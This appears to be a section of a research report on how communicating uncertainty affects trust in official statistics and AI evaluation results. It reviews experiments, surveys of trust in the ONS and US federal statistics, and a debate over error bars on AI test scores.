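*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the 28 had found no effect. Most used fictitious communicators, so they are weak evidence of how people respond to an organisation they already like or dislike. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts had a small negative effect (d = −0.12). People who followed the census dispute saw both kinds of uncertainty at once, and they might have responded better to an error range alone.

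### Unwelcome evidence and later corrections

An average effect near zero can result from opposite reactions that cancel out. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested this in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), with one study of 600 people on Covid vaccines and another of 1,001 on extreme weather. In the vaccine study, people read either that vaccination was linked to a type of facial paralysis or that it was not. Half the texts also said that the evidence was uncertain and explained why. Admitting uncertainty lowered people's trust when the evidence fitted what they already believed and raised it when the evidence contradicted their beliefs.

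Van der Bles and colleagues had looked for a similar pattern with migration figures and found none, possibly because those figures were not provocative enough. If the newer result holds more widely, it matters for legitimacy, which depends on how people respond to numbers whose implications they dislike. But these people may trust a source more because its stated uncertainty gives them a reason to discount the evidence, which does not mean they would accept a decision based on that evidence.

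Most experiments also end before anyone learns that a number was wrong. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports a randomised trial that continued past that point. People first read a vaccine announcement that expressed either certainty or uncertainty, then learned that the vaccine worked less well than announced. Trust in the government representative generally fell, but *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* notes that it fell less among people who had read the uncertain version. That version combined a range, an explanation and other wording, so the trial cannot show which of these helped.

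This trial fits the census dispute better than the simpler experiments do. Judging by its results, the Bureau's mistake may have been waiting so long to admit the errors in its 2010 counts.

### How analysts handle deliberate noise

In most of these experiments, people only read a number. Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025), in *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, watched 15 people with data-science experience work with figures deliberately altered to protect privacy. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes page views by country in two such forms. One rounds each count up to the next hundred and leaves out pages with 1,000 views or fewer. The other uses differential privacy. The researchers wrote documentation for both, with advice from five experts.

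Participants found rounding easier to understand, and they readily used simple error figures from the documentation. They struggled to work out the uncertainty when they combined several counts. Suppose an analyst adds up 25 of them. If the noise in each count is independent, with a standard deviation of 30 views, the total has a standard deviation of

30 × √25 = 150 views

Rounding up is different because every error goes in the same direction. It adds about 50 views to a typical count, so the total is about 25 × 50 = 1,250 views too high unless the analyst subtracts the excess. Participants were better at designing simulations to measure the error in the differentially private data, where they could imitate the noise.

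The study complicates the case for the Commerce Department's 2026 order, which prefers coarsening methods such as rounding. Although readers grasp rounded figures more easily, analysts may have more trouble handling the errors that rounding introduces. Several participants also assumed that because the differentially private data were more useful, they must protect people less. Fifteen interviews can reveal such misunderstandings but can't show how common they are. The data were also page views, which didn't affect anyone's funding or voting district.

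### People who use official statistics and people who do not

Unlike most of the experiments, surveys measure trust in real institutions, but they cannot easily show what causes it. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation calls the evidence on how much people trust official statistics, and why, "disjointed". Surveys do consistently find that people who use the statistics trust them more than people who don't.

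NatCen's *Public Confidence in Official Statistics* surveyed 2,364 British adults in late 2023 about the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the main statistics agency. NORC's *Understanding Federal Data Use to Inform Investments in Federal Statistics* (2026) draws on 8,959 responses collected from American adults between June 2025 and January 2026.

| Survey | Frequent users who trust the statistics | Other people who trust them |
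|---|---|---|
| NatCen, on ONS statistics | 98% | 80% of non-users |
| NORC, on US federal statistics | 73% | 51% of other adults |

The American and British results are not strictly comparable because the American question offered only two answers, while the British results leave out people who gave no opinion. Frequent users made up 4 percent of the British sample, or roughly 95 people. Only about a fifth of the households contacted took part, and people who distrust official bodies may be less willing to answer a survey commissioned by one.

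NORC suggests that familiarity with an agency's methods and safeguards may build trust. People who already trust the figures may also be more likely to use them, and education affects both trust and use. In Britain, 55 percent of people with degrees had used ONS statistics, compared with 13 percent of those with no qualifications, and graduates also trusted them more. Frequent use does not guarantee support for a particular change, since experienced users led the resistance to the Census Bureau's new method.

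Among Britons who trusted ONS statistics, 63 percent said the agency had no vested interest in the results or did not manipulate them, while 56 percent cited its expertise. The most common complaint among those who distrusted the figures was that politicians misrepresented them. Respondents chose from a fixed list, so some may have picked reasons they would not have thought of themselves. Still, if people judge AI scores in the same way, a developer's expertise will not make up for its interest in the outcome.

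Americans' trust in federal statistics has declined since 2025, though survey estimates of the decline differ. SSRS's *The Publics Views on the Value of Federal Statistics* (2026) found that the share who tend to trust them fell from 53 to 47 percent in a year. The American Statistical Association's *Assessing and Monitoring the Health of Federal Statistics* puts the share at 51 percent in September 2026, down from 55 percent in June 2025, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

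AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 adults, found that the share with a lot of trust in federal information on jobs and unemployment had fallen from 25 percent in 2024 to 15 percent. Trust in federal information on health care and abortion also fell by ten points, which suggests that President Trump's dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner in August 2025 was not the main cause. If it had been, trust in jobs information should have fallen more than trust in the other topics.

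Party loyalty may also affect trust. YouGov found that the share of Americans who think most or all government statistics are accurate fell from 36 percent in March 2025 to 23 percent in a later poll. In the later poll, 20 percent of Democrats and 3 percent of Republicans said that none of the statistics are reliable. Because the president was a Republican, that gap could reflect dislike of the party in power or a reaction to what it did to the agencies. The poll cannot separate the two.

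### Promises of confidentiality

Statistical agencies also defend noise and other protections by arguing that people will not answer honestly, or at all, unless they trust the agency to keep their answers secret. Experiments on the wording of confidentiality promises only modestly support this argument. *Confidentiality assurances and response*, a review of earlier experiments, found that stronger assurances raised response only when the questions were sensitive, and then only slightly.

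The census asks fairly few sensitive questions. Dillman, Singer and Clark sent forms with the 1990 US census questions to a national sample of 30,000 households and varied the messages that came with them. Response rates did not differ significantly between the two confidentiality assurances they tested. A notice that the law required a reply raised the response rate, even when it appeared only on the envelope.

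These experiments varied what the agency promised but not how it protected people's answers. They cannot show how many people would stop responding after a real breach, or after learning that an outsider could reconstruct their records. Apparently, no published experiment has compared response rates between people told that an agency will protect their answers with noise and people told that it will use rounding. The response rate for the American Community Survey fell from 95 percent in 2000 to 85 percent in 2023, even though answering is compulsory, but a decline that long could have many causes.

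### AI results without intervals

AI developers have often published test results as single figures. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (March 2025) criticised this practice, pointing out that companies were giving exact scores for risks that are extremely hard to measure. Gelman, a statistician, advised developers to repeat their runs from different starting points to get a rough minimum for the uncertainty. To capture more of it, they would also have to model how they collected the data or recalculate the result on different samples.

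Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, replied that the company did measure error bars internally. He attributed their absence from published results to bad historical convention, laziness and the attempt to write for a worldwide audience. He also raised a real technical difficulty, which is that even the sample size can be ambiguous. His example was a test with 150 questions and ten attempts at each. For a model that scores 80 percent, the usual 95 percent margin is

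1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n)

The margin of error is 6.4 percentage points if n is the 150 questions and 2 points if n is all 1,500 attempts. The larger margin is right if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, because repeating the question then adds no information. Neither margin accounts for the possibility that a second training run would produce a slightly different model, or that the questions represent the danger poorly.

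This difficulty is a reason to explain intervals rather than omit them. Anthropic had by then published a paper recommending error bars, but the companies' release reports still generally lacked them. Practice may have improved since. Papers on the 2026 biology trials with novices included intervals, and METR publishes them with its time horizon estimates. But these are research papers and an outside evaluator's estimates, so they don't show whether developers now include intervals in their own reports.

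The experiments on official figures give developers little reason to fear that publishing a score as a range would destroy public trust. A danger score is a harder case, though, because its range may straddle a threshold, and the company can then cite one end while its critics cite the other. None of the experiments on unemployment or Covid figures gave readers a stake in which end was right.

### The missing experiments on AI evaluations

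People's general attitudes to AI are weak evidence of whether they trust those who test it. In the AP-NORC poll, only 9 percent of Americans were extremely or very confident that information from AI was reliable. That figure measures trust in what chatbots tell people, and someone who distrusts a chatbot may still believe a laboratory that calls it dangerous. Asking people whether they would rather have companies, governments or independent experts test a model would not show whether they would accept an unwelcome result from the tester they chose.

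No published experiment appears to have shown the public or policymakers the same dangerous-capability result while varying who ran the test, who paid for it or how much of the evidence was open to inspection. Researchers could use the BBC design to show randomly chosen readers an identical finding attributed to a developer, a government institute or an independent evaluator, with or without redactions, and ask whether a regulator should delay the model because of it. To measure legitimacy as well as trust, they would need to include people who would lose from a delay, such as the developer's employees and customers, and people who would bear the risk of a release.
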